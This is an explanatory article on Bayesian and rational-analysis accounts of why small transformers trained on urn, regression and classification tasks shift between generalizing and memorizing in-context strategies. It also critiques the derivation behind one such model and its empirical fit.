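# Rational-analysis models of how networks choose between memorizing and generalizing in-context strategies

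## Two strategies a network can learn from a finite set of tasks

A network does in-context learning when it uses examples in its prompt to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually supply the fourth translation. The ability drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. Much of what researchers know about how it arises comes from training far smaller networks on artificial data so simple that the best possible prediction has a formula.

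These networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence and outputs a probability for every symbol that could come next or, for numerical data, a single number. During training, an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The loss contains no term for in-context learning, so if the ability appears, it is because the earlier part of a sequence helps predict the later part.

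A network trained on sequences from a limited number of tasks can do well on them in two ways. It can store the tasks and use the prompt only to recognize which one is present, or it can learn a procedure that works out any task of the same kind from the prompt alone. Only the second strategy helps with a task that was absent from training. Which strategy the network learns depends on how many tasks it saw and how long it trained, and this dependence is odd enough to have led to several competing explanations. One of them uses rational analysis, a method from cognitive science introduced by the psychologist John R. Anderson, which explains a learner's behavior as the best adaptation to its environment, given its goal and its computational limits. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to transformers and describes training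 as a Bayesian weighing of the two strategies.

### The experiment

Nearly all the work on this question uses the same design. The experimenter picks a source distribution over tasks and draws a fixed set of D tasks from it, where D is called the task diversity. To make each training sequence, a program picks one of the D tasks at random and generates data from it. The network trains on many such sequences, without labels identifying the task behind each one.

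In the simplest version, a task is an urn holding balls of m colors in fixed proportions, and a sequence is a series of draws with replacement from that urn. The source distribution is a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every set of proportions equally likely. In the linear-regression version, a task is a vector **w** of m numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and a sequence consists of pairs (**x**, y) in which y equals **w** · **x** plus noise. The network sees several pairs and then has to predict y for a new **x**.

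This design allows an in-distribution test, on fresh sequences from the D training tasks, and an out-of-distribution test, on sequences from new tasks drawn from the same source. A network that has only stored its training tasks will do well on the first test and badly on the second.

### Two Bayesian predictors

Researchers use Bayesian statistics to define "storing the tasks" and "working out the task" precisely. A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns to the possible tasks before seeing the prompt. To get the posterior, the reasoner multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood (the probability of the prompt under that task) and rescales the results to sum to one. Averaging the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by the posterior, gives the lowest expected loss of any method if the prior matches the true distribution of tasks.

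The experiment offers two priors that fit that description. The memorizing predictor M uses a prior spread evenly over the D training tasks and gives no probability to anything else:

$$M(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p(w_d \mid \text{prompt})\, f(\text{next} \mid w_d)$$

Here $f(\text{next} \mid w_d)$ is the prediction one would make if one knew that task d was at work. The generalizing predictor G takes the source distribution itself as its prior, so an integral over all possible tasks replaces the sum:

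$$G(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(w \mid \text{prompt})\, f(\text{next} \mid w)\, dw$$

M is optimal for in-distribution sequences and G for out-of-distribution ones. Both use the prompt, so both are in-context learning in the broad sense. Several early papers use the term only for G, so their reports that in-context learning emerges or vanishes refer to G.

The word "memorizing" can also mislead. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), who study the urn setting in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* and call it a topic model, object that M stores the D tasks but none of the individual training sequences. M performs well on sequences the network has never seen, as long as they come from a familiar task. They prefer to call M the specialised predictor.

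For urns both formulas are short. Let $n_k$ be the number of balls of color k in the prompt. M scores each training urn by the likelihood of these counts and averages the urns' proportions:

$$M(k) = \frac{\sum_{d} w_d^{(k)} \prod_{j} \big(w_d^{(j)}\big)^{n_j}}{\sum_{d} \prod_{j} \big(w_d^{(j)}\big)^{n_j}}$$

G needs no list of urns at all. With C balls in the prompt it is the add-one rule, which counts each color as though one extra ball of it had already appeared:

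$$G(k) = \frac{n_k + 1}{C + m}$$

The appendix to Wurgaft and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives the denominator as C, which makes the probabilities sum to more than one. Cagnetta and Christensen state the normalized rule.

In an example with two colors, one training urn has a 0.9 chance of red, the other has a 0.2 chance, and the prompt is red, red, blue. The first urn produces that sequence with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives posterior probabilities of about 0.72 and 0.28. M therefore predicts that the next ball is red with probability 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2, or about 0.70. G uses only the counts and predicts red with probability (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60.

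The gap between 0.70 and 0.60 is small because three balls are weak evidence. The predictions differ much more after a longer prompt from an unfamiliar urn. If an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls yields ten of each, G predicts 0.50. M can only weight its two known urns, and the second is far more likely than the first to produce these draws, so M predicts 0.20. With more balls from the same urn, M would put even more weight on the second urn, although its proportions are wrong.

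In regression M has the same structure. It weights each training vector by how well that vector fits the examples, where σ² is the variance of the noise:

$$\hat{w}_M = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_d^\top x_i)^2\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_{d'}^\top x_i)^2\big)}\; w_d$$

G turns out to be ridge regression, an old statistical method that fits a line to the examples while shrinking the coefficients somewhat toward zero:

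$$\hat{w}_G = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of X are the example inputs and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, the training slopes are 2 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. Given a single example at x = 1, y = 1, M estimates a slope of 1.99, because 2 fits the example far better than −1 does, while G estimates 0.80.

Classification works a little differently. A task is an item with a fixed label, one sequence shows many such pairs, and the network must label a final query item that is a noisy copy of one of those before it. M compares the query with the D stored items and ignores the context altogether. G compares the query with the items in the context and copies the label of whichever it resembles. (When the tasks are Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before, two strategies are too few: Park, Lubana and Tanaka (2024),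 in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found four, and Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, take up the same setting.)

### Measuring which predictor a network resembles

Since M and G are explicit functions, one can feed all three, network included, the same prompts and compare the outputs without looking inside the network. Wurgaft and colleagues condense the comparison into one number, the relative distance. Write h for the network and d(·,·) for a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions lie:

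$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)} + 1\right)$$

A network scores 0 if its outputs match G, 1 if they match M, and 0.5 if they are equally far from both. In the urn example, where the two predictors are 0.10 apart, a network that gave red a probability of 0.68 would be 0.08 from G and 0.02 from M, and would score 0.8. For real networks, Wurgaft and colleagues measure distance with squared error in regression and, where the outputs are probabilities, with a symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

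The score assumes that the network lies on a line between G and M, which may not be true. Early in training, a regression network may predict the average value every time, which resembles neither, and the score can then fall below 0 or above 1. Wurgaft and colleagues find this rare and clamp such values to 0 or 1. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because a network far from both predictors scores the same as one halfway between them. They therefore also plot the absolute distances, which show that after a short initial phase the trained networks stay close to M, to G, or to a mixture of them.

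One can plot the relative distance as color on a map with D on one axis and the number of training steps on the other. Wurgaft and colleagues drew such maps for urns, regression and classification, with D between 4 and 4,096 and mostly 100,000 training steps. In all three settings, the map divides into a region of M and a region of G, with a fairly sharp border between them. Two findings that earlier researchers had reported separately correspond to moving across this map in different directions.

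### The first reports

Walking along the D axis, with the length of training fixed, one crosses from M to G. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had already shown that the number of tasks, along with the size of the model and the settings of the optimizer, decides whether a network memorizes, generalizes or fails to train at all. The following year Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, located the change in regression, where they could compute both predictors exactly. (By "non-Bayesian" they meant that the network departs from M. G is Bayesian too, with a different prior.)

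Their regression vectors had 8 dimensions, each prompt held up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. The main network had 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, its error followed M's, which was very low on the training tasks but high on new tasks. With more tasks, it began to beat M on new tasks, and eventually it matched ridge regression.

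This gradual drift may only mean that the network had not finished learning its tasks. So Raventós and colleagues held D fixed and supplied more sequences per task, which should push any network toward M. It did at lower task diversities, but the effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that point, the extra data moved the network closer to ridge regression. They called this point the task-diversity threshold. More generally, the term means the number of training tasks above which a network trained for a given time behaves like G.

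The threshold depends on the network, how it is trained, and the dimension of the tasks. For a smaller network with 4 layers, it fell between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it. It roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, growing much more slowly than the number of vectors needed to cover the space, which is exponential in the dimension. Raventós and colleagues also concluded that above the threshold, generalization persists however long training continues, but Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this.

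The other approach keeps D fixed and follows a single network through training. The early evidence comes from classification. Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that transformers learn to read labels off the context when the data has many rare classes and items that arrive in clusters. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used the setup that most favored this behavior and trained most of their networks for 50 million steps, up from 500,000 in the earlier study.

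The data were 1,600 classes of handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, with 20 images of each. Each training sequence showed eight labeled images and then a query image. Three of the eight belonged to the query's class, so a network could copy the label from the context. Each class also kept its label throughout training, so the network could instead store the label in its weights. Singh and colleagues used two tests to distinguish these strategies. In the first, they randomly relabeled two classes as 0 and 1 for each sequence, so only copying could beat chance. In the second, they left the query's class out of the context, so only stored labels could help.

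Accuracy on the copying test rose to a peak, then fell until the ability was gone. Meanwhile, accuracy on the stored-label test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Singh and colleagues called this transience. It appeared in networks of different depths and when they replaced the images with word representations from a language model. More classes made the peak higher and the decline more gradual. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline entirely. They ran each experiment with only two random seeds, but the results from both agreed.

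The result is strange because every training sequence in the longer runs contained the answer, so copying was enough. Chan and colleagues had seen the ability fade in some runs, but some of the training sequences in those runs contained no matching label, and the network had to store labels to get them right. In the longer runs, the network labeled every training sequence correctly. The loss could still fall because it depends on how much probability the network gives to the right label, so perhaps stored labels made the predictions a little more confident. Singh and colleagues measured accuracy rather than distance from M and G. Wurgaft and colleagues measured those distances for a simplified classification task and found the same shift from G to M, although often at only one or two values of D.

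The third thing to explain is the order in which the two strategies appear, which is clearest in regression. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) repeats the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues with D ranging from 2 to about a million, and tracks the error on new tasks during training. With 2 to 8 tasks, the networks never generalized, and with 16 to 64 they did so partially. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the error on new tasks fell until it equaled that of ridge regression, then rose again, ending between the errors of G and M. With 4,096 or more tasks, it fell and stayed low for the rest of training. This boundary is lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found for their main network, but the criteria also differ. This one is based on comparing finished networks with M and G, while theirs is based on whether extra data moves the network toward M or toward G.

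The learning curves of Raventós and colleagues have the same shape. Below the threshold, the distance between their smaller network and ridge regression shrinks during training and then grows again. The training step at which it is smallest increases roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, D, up to about 1,000 tasks.

The urn task shows the same pattern when the amount of data varies instead of the number of training steps. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on collections of different sizes, with 32 symbols, 512 urns and 128 draws per sequence. As the collection grew, the losses on familiar and new urns at first fell together toward the loss of the add-one rule. The loss on familiar urns then kept falling to that of M, while the loss on new urns rose. No one has reported the reverse change, from a settled M to G, as the normal result of longer training in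 any of these settings. With very few tasks, however, networks can skip the first stage and go straight to M, as Wurgaft and colleagues observed.

### Why generalize at all, and why first?

It follows from M's definition that no predictor can have a lower expected loss on sequences from the training tasks, which are the only sequences the network trains on. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call this paradoxical because a learner that fully achieved its training objective would treat every prompt as coming from one of the D tasks and could never solve a new one. Any observed generalization must therefore come from a failure to reach the optimum.

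The difference in loss between M and G is often small. In the urn setting, Cagnetta and Christensen calculate that for long prompts, G's loss per ball is about (m − 1)/(2C) higher than that of an observer who knows which urn is in use. With 8 colors and 128 balls, this is 0.027 nats (units of loss under natural logarithms). M's excess loss falls exponentially once the prompt is long enough to single out one urn among D, which takes a number of balls proportional to log D. M's advantage therefore lies mainly in the middle of the prompt, where there is enough evidence to recognize an urn but too little to estimate one from scratch. The advantage also shrinks as D grows, because a dense enough collection of urns closely approximates the source distribution.

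A small advantage might explain why a network is slow to reach M, but not why it arrives at G in the meantime. M and G still differed by then, since M was clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks at the threshold that Raventós and colleagues measured. They also tested whether the network was running a blurred version of M, in which it remembers each task only roughly. To do this, they replaced each stored vector with a cloud of nearby vectors and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. Their network still did better than the blurred predictor.

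Limited capacity in the weights may well help explain why networks learn G at very high D, since enlarging the small network of Raventós and colleagues raised its threshold. But in the range where transience occurs, the same network later moves to M, or most of the way there, with the same number of weights, so it already had the capacity while it was behaving like G. A shortage of capacity would also predict, at most, some imperfect substitute for M, and there are countless possible substitutes. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that networks settle on the one that matches the process from which the tasks were drawn, even though training exposes them to only D samples from it. Networks reach this substitute before M, although the loss does not reward correct predictions for tasks outside the training set.

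## Training as Bayesian weighting of two strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and their coauthors attribute this order to the simplicity of G. M must contain a description of every training task, while G needs only a short rule. They propose that training balances this difference in complexity against the difference in loss. G dominates while the network has learned little from the data, and later M's better fit outweighs its complexity. Their formula for this tradeoff has three adjustable parameters and predicts a network's outputs from the number of tasks and the length of training.

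### Rational analysis

In 1990, John Anderson proposed explaining behavior by the problem the mind has to solve, rather than by the machinery that produces the behavior. The researcher identifies the problem, derives the best possible solution, and checks whether people behave accordingly. If they do, the problem accounts for the behavior, even if nobody yet knows which brain processes carry it out. Many such problems are inductive, meaning that the observations leave several explanations open, and Bayes' rule gives the best way to choose between them. Anderson used this approach to build Bayesian models of memory, categorization, causal learning and problem solving.

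People have limited time and memory, so they may be unable to find the ideal solution. Anderson's method allowed for such limits, and later researchers made them central. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) treat human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. On this view, someone who uses a rule of thumb because the exact calculation would take too long may be behaving optimally.

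To apply the method to a transformer, Wurgaft and colleagues treat the training data as the environment and the training loss as the goal. For the limits, which come from what the architecture and the optimizer make difficult, they assume that networks learn less from each further training step and are biased toward simple solutions. Without any limits, the best response to the training data would be M from the start. The simplicity bias therefore has to explain why networks ever behave like G, and the slow learning has to explain why they do so for so long.

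This kind of explanation does not depend on the network's internal mechanism, so it can apply across settings where the mechanisms differ. In some classification experiments, networks generalize using an induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it. Induction heads cannot explain transience in the urn task, where Wurgaft and colleagues observed it in one-layer networks that never form induction heads.

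### Two levels of inference

Wurgaft and colleagues call their model hierarchical because it uses Bayesian inference at two levels. At the lower level, M and G each use the prompt to weigh possible tasks. At the upper level, the training data determine how much weight M and G receive. Many earlier Bayesian accounts had only the lower level. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), for instance, models in-context learning as updating a single prior over tasks with each example in the prompt.

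"Hierarchical" can also describe the data, as in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026), where a program generates training sequences by drawing a task and then drawing observations from it. In cognitive science, a hierarchical Bayesian model usually describes a learner who acquires a prior from experience. For example, a child who has opened several bags of marbles and found a single color in each may guess the color of every marble in a new bag after seeing just one. Choosing between M and G is learning of this kind because they differ only in their priors.

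The network's prediction is a weighted average:

$$h(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = p(M)\, M(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) + p(G)\, G(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here p(M) and p(G) are the posterior probabilities of the two predictors after training, and they sum to one. In the earlier two-urn example, M gives red a probability of 0.70 and G gives it 0.60, so a weight of 0.8 on M produces an output of 0.68. That output had a relative distance of 0.8, the same as the weight on M, so we can use the relative distance to estimate p(M).

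Park, Lubana and Tanaka had already described networks as mixtures of strategies, but they fitted the mixing weights separately for each combination of task diversity and training time. For many of Wurgaft and colleagues' maps, that method would require more than 900 fitted numbers per map. A formula for the weights needs far fewer fitted numbers and can also make predictions for combinations not used in the fitting.

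### Evidence from the training data

The formula is easier to derive for odds than for probabilities. Bayes' rule gives

$$\eta = \log\frac{p(M \mid \text{data})}{p(G \mid \text{data})} = \log\frac{p(\text{data} \mid M)}{p(\text{data} \mid G)} + \log\frac{p(M)}{p(G)}$$

In this equation, "data" means the training data, and η (eta) is the log posterior odds, which are positive when M is the more probable predictor and negative when G is. The first term on the right is the log of the Bayes factor, which measures how much better M predicts the training data than G does. The second is the log prior odds, the preference for one predictor over the other before training, when their probabilities are p(M) and p(G).

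The Bayes factor can be computed from the two predictors' losses. The loss on an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it, so the log probability of N observations is −N times the average loss. Let ΔL be G's average loss minus M's on sequences from the training tasks. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, the log Bayes factor for M over G after N observations is N × ΔL.

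Networks learn far more slowly than an ideal reasoner would. The settings that Wurgaft and colleagues used include urns with 8 colors, 128 draws per sequence and 64 sequences per training step. If M's advantage is only 0.01 nats per ball, each step supplies 64 × 128 × 0.01, or about 82 nats of evidence for M. A table of 256 urns, with 8 numbers of 32 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, or about 45,000 nats. An ideal reasoner who penalized M for every one of those bits would still switch to it after about 550 steps. Wurgaft's team trained networks for 2 million steps to see them make the switch at this task diversity.

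They model the slowness with a power law, a form that researchers have often found in the loss curves of neural networks:

$$L(N) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

From here on, N counts training steps. L(∞) is the level toward which the loss falls, A sets how far above that level it starts, and α sets how quickly it comes down. The next step is to convert N into an effective amount of data, meaning the amount from which an ideal reasoner would have learned as much as the network has. To do so, Wurgaft and colleagues add up the network's excess loss, its height above L(∞), over all N steps. They then divide by the loss that they take an ideal learner to remove in a single update, which is the average loss $L_Q$ of the predictor Q that the network is learning (either M or G):

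$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{L_Q}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The approximation holds for α between 0 and 1. The constant γ absorbs A, $L_Q$, a numerical factor, and the effects of batch size and sequence length. If α is 0.5, training a network 100 times longer, for a million steps instead of ten thousand, gives it only 10 times as much effective data. Replacing N with the effective data gives a log Bayes factor of $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\Delta L$.

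### A prior that favors short programs

The prior odds represent the bias toward simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a predictor is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. Flipping a coin for each bit produces a particular K-bit program with probability $2^{-K}$. Algorithmic information theory uses this probability as a general-purpose prior, so each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability.

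A bit of program length need not cost a transformer the same amount as it costs an ordinary computer. Wurgaft and colleagues allow for this by raising K to a power β, which they fit to the network's behavior:

$$p(Q) \propto 2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}}$$

When β is below 1, each additional bit lowers a strategy's prior by a smaller factor than the one before. Suppose G takes 10,000 bits and M takes 90,000. If β is 1, the prior odds against M are $2^{80{,}000}$ to 1. If β is 0.5, the prior depends on the square root of K, which is 100 for G and 300 for M, so the odds shrink to $2^{200}$ to 1.

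Many settings of a network's weights produce the same predictor. In the derivation, the prior probability of M is the total prior probability of all the settings that produce M, and likewise for G. Only this total matters, because settings that make identical predictions fit the data equally well. The simplicity assumption replaces this total with $2^{-K^{\beta}}$. The assumption concerns where training tends to lead and is not derived from the transformer's architecture.

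No algorithm can compute K in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate an upper bound by compression. They take the Python code for each predictor, without comments or superfluous spaces, and any data the predictor has to store. In the urn setting, M has to store the table of urn proportions. They replace the stored numbers with the differences between successive entries, which can expose regularities, then compress the code and data with four standard programs (lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd) and take the smallest result. The code for G is the same size however many tasks there are. M's table gains a row with every new urn, and random numbers hardly compress, so M's complexity grows roughly in proportion to D.

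Putting the evidence and the prior together gives the central formula of the account:

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The complexity term is shorthand for $\ln 2 \times (K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})$, with the factor ln 2 converting bits to nats. Despite the notation, it is a difference between two powers and not a power of the difference. The sigmoid function turns η back into a probability:

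$$p(M) = \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}$$

The two predictors have equal weight when η is 0. M's weight is 0.88 when η is 2 and 0.12 when η is −2.

The experimenter chooses N and D. Wurgaft and colleagues calculate ΔL by running M and G on sequences from the training tasks, and they estimate the complexities by compression. They fit the remaining parameters, α, β and γ, to the network's outputs, using the same three values for every task diversity and every stage of training on a map. With these values, p(M) and the measured relative distance have correlations of 0.98 or higher.

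### The time of the switch

M and G have equal weight when η is zero. Solving for N gives the training time at which a network crosses from G to M:

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive this time is to the complexity term and the loss difference. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, so that the exponent outside the brackets is 2. With a complexity term of 100 and a loss difference of 0.1, the ratio in the brackets is 1,000, and the network switches after 1 million steps. Doubling the complexity term to 200 moves the switch to 4 million steps. Also halving the loss difference to 0.05 raises the ratio to 4,000 and moves the switch to 16 million steps.

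The change in the original case is abrupt. After 10,000 steps, η is −90 and M has practically no weight. M reaches a weight of 0.12 at about 960,000 steps and 0.88 at about 1,040,000. The reason becomes visible if one writes the formula in terms of the crossover time:

$$\eta = \Delta K^{\beta}\left[\left(\frac{N}{N^{*}}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1\right]$$

The complexity term therefore determines both when the switch happens and how sudden it is. If the term were 4 instead of 100 and the crossover still came at 1 million steps, M's weight would rise from 0.12 at 250,000 steps to 0.88 at 2.25 million. Wurgaft and colleagues observed networks with many tasks drifting slowly toward M over a whole run, which would be impossible under a penalty in the hundreds. Raw compressed sizes run to thousands of bits, so β must shrink them for the model to fit. When the team removed β, the penalty on M became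 much too severe.

At a fixed D, the formula predicts transience, with G dominating first and M later. At the start of training, the evidence term is zero and η equals minus the complexity term, so G has most of the weight if M is the more complex predictor. Further training increases the evidence for M until M has more weight than G. M's average loss on the training tasks cannot exceed G's, so additional training can only raise η or leave it unchanged. The formula therefore rules out a later return from M to G, which matches the experiments so far.

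With very few tasks, M's table is tiny, so the complexity term is close to zero. A little evidence is then enough to favor M, which would explain why some networks adopt M from the start.

The same formula gives the task-diversity threshold when N is fixed and D increases. Each added task makes M more complex, and a denser set of tasks also brings M's predictions closer to G's. Both changes lower η. The threshold is the value of D at which η reaches zero, or equivalently, the value at which the crossover time equals the length of the run.

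Such a threshold moves as training continues. Suppose the crossover times of 1, 4 and 16 million steps in the invented example belong to three increasing values of D. A researcher who stops after 2 million steps will find M at the lowest value and G at the other two. After 5 million steps, the middle network will also have switched to M, so the threshold will seem higher. On this account, the threshold and transience are the same boundary on the map, crossed by changing D in the first case and training time in the second.

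Wurgaft and colleagues also used the formula to predict that the crossover time grows faster than linearly with D, but this depends on the fitted values and on how quickly the loss difference between M and G shrinks as tasks are added. If M's complexity is proportional to D and much larger than G's, the complexity term contributes a factor of $D^{\beta/(1-\alpha)}$ to the crossover time. When α and β are both 0.5, this factor is D, so any faster growth must come from the shrinking loss difference.

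If M and G become practically identical, ΔL approaches zero and the crossover time goes to infinity. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the network would then keep generalizing no matter how long it trained.

### Weak points in the derivation

The formula compares only M with G, so it does not explain how a network acquires G. Taken literally, it gives G most of the weight before the first training step, although an untrained network cannot predict anything. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the earliest part of training. They compare the network with the best mixture of M and G throughout training and apply their model only once the mismatch has fallen close to its minimum. They call this point the two-hypotheses threshold.

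In regression, some networks begin by always predicting the average, a strategy even simpler than G but much worse at fitting the data. Adding it as a third candidate would extend the same tradeoff, with networks favoring the constant prediction first, then G, then M. It is harder to account for the many other possible strategies, such as storing half of the urns and treating the rest as unknown. The two-predictor formula cannot show that G is preferable to all such compromises, because it assigns them no probability. The justification for leaving them out is empirical, since mixtures of M and G describe the networks well after the early phase.

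The derivation of the effective data also has a gap, because the constant γ contains the predictor's average loss, which differs between M and G. If each predictor had its own γ, multiplying the effective data by $L_Q$ would cancel the loss and leave $A N^{1-\alpha}$, apart from a numerical factor, for both M and G. The evidence term would then disappear from the odds, and no amount of training would favor M. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by using one γ for both predictors and for every D.

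The approximation is reasonable in the urn setting. With 8 colors, even a perfectly informed predictor has an average loss of about 1.72 nats per ball because the draws are random, whereas in prompts of 128 balls M and G differ by less than a tenth of a nat. The approximation is harder to defend in regression, where the noise is small. With 8 dimensions, G needs about 8 examples to estimate a vector from scratch, while M can often identify one of a few dozen stored vectors after two or three. Their average losses on short prompts can therefore differ widely.

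The sum over training steps is an odd measure of learning. Wurgaft and colleagues describe it as the loss that the network has removed, but it adds up the loss that remained at each step, so a network whose loss fell faster would end up with less effective data. The sum makes more sense as a measure of how much was left to learn from at each step, since small errors produce small corrections. Wurgaft and colleagues also fit α to the network's predictions instead of reading it off the loss curve, so the fitted value need not match the power law that motivated it. The factor $N^{1-\alpha}$ is therefore best treated as a plausible guess about how evidence accumulates, which the fit can support or undermine.

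A similar difficulty affects the complexity estimate. Both predictors call functions from the PyTorch software library, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave out of the compression, reasoning that it would add the same amount to both. A shared amount cancels only if β is 1. In the example with 10,000 and 90,000 bits and β at 0.5, the two sizes differed by 200 after being raised to the power β. If a shared library added a million bits to each predictor, that difference would fall to about 39. A different β could partly compensate, but this means the fitted β can be interpreted only in relation to the choice of what to compress.

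The last simplification concerns the prompt. A prompt is also evidence about whether M or G will predict well, and a fully Bayesian model would use it to update their weights:

$$p(M \mid \text{training data, prompt}) \propto p(M \mid \text{training data}) \times p(\text{prompt} \mid M)$$

Wurgaft and colleagues leave out the final factor. In their appendix they call the weight from training a "pretraining prior", but their final formula multiplies it directly by each predictor's output. M and G still update their posteriors over the urns as balls appear, but their relative weight stays fixed at the value set by training.

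*Learning Source Structure* (2026), by contrast, uses a Bayesian reference predictor that does update at the upper level. The paper trains transformers on sequences from three families of sources. When the training data mix all three, the predictor treats the family as another unknown and weights each family's predictions by how well that family accounts for the sequence so far.

The two-urn example shows how much the missing factor can matter. After ten red and ten blue balls from an unfamiliar urn, M predicted red with probability 0.20 and G with probability 0.50. If the two have equal weights after training, the fixed-weight formula gives 0.35. But that prompt is about 47 times as probable under G as under M, so updating on it would reduce M's weight to about 0.02 and raise the prediction to 0.49.

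A prompt from a familiar urn, such as the one with a 0.9 chance of red, has the opposite effect. Eighteen red balls and two blue ones are about three times as probable under M as under G, so an initial weight of 0.5 on M would rise to 0.75. Wurgaft and colleagues fit and test their formula only on prompts from the training tasks and leave new tasks to future work. Unfamiliar prompts would be a sharper test, because fixed and updated weights can give very different predictions there.

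### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues called their networks non-Bayesian above the threshold because the outputs departed from M. Wurgaft and colleagues think the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. G can be the right choice even for a learner that has seen only the training tasks, if it starts with a strong preference for simple predictors and has not yet gathered enough evidence to overcome it. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a simplicity bias and diminishing returns from training data.

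Almost any behavior can look Bayesian if the prior is chosen after seeing it. This is a problem here to some extent, because α, β and γ are all fitted and β has no independent justification. But much of the formula is fixed in advance, since M and G follow from the design of the experiment, and the loss difference and compressed sizes are calculated without using the network. The formula could easily have failed, because a single choice of α, β and γ has to cover a thousandfold range of task diversity. If it had needed a new β for each number of tasks, the simplicity prior would not have explained the results.

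## How well the fitted Bayesian model predicts trained transformers

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 maps of training time against task diversity (D). For each map they trained 11 transformers, one for every doubling of D from 4 to 4,096, and fitted α, β and γ once for all 11. The formula closely matched the transformers on the urn, regression and classification tasks. But the test was in some ways easier than the high scores suggest, because the formula was mostly interpolating within maps that the team had already used to fit it.

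### The networks and the fit

The networks were small versions of GPT-NeoX, an open-source transformer design for language models. They had one attention head per layer and represented each position in a sequence with 64 numbers. The urn networks had only one layer. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. At 64 sequences per step, an urn network trained on 6.4 million sequences. Each larger set of tasks included the smaller ones, so the network with 8 urns trained on the 4 urns from the smallest run plus 4 new ones. This makes the 11 runs easier to compare than if each set had been drawn afresh.

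From map to map, they varied the number of colors or dimensions, the context length, and the width of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. Urns had 8, 12 or 16 colors and sequences of 128, 256 or 320 draws. Regression used the same three dimensions with context lengths of 16, 32 or 64, and classification used 8 or 16 dimensions with context lengths of 128, 256 or 384. The MLP was 32, 256 or 512 units wide, except that all the 16-dimensional classification networks had a width of 256. (These combinations, which the appendix lists, come to 66 maps and not 72.)

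Each map is a grid of N and D values. At each combination, the team compared the formula's output with the network's on sequences from the training tasks. They fitted α, β and γ to minimize this difference on 80 percent of the combinations and kept the other 20 percent for testing. In three classification maps, they also corrected G's complexity by hand.

The team computed the loss difference between M and G with a median of means, which splits the losses into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. A simple average is unreliable because a few early positions in a sequence can produce very large losses while most later ones produce almost none.

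### What the scores measure

Wurgaft and colleagues compare the formula's outputs with the network's, averaged over the maps in each setting. They also compare the formula's weight on M, p(M), with the network's measured relative distance.

| Setting | Match between outputs | Correlation of p(M) with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
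| Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

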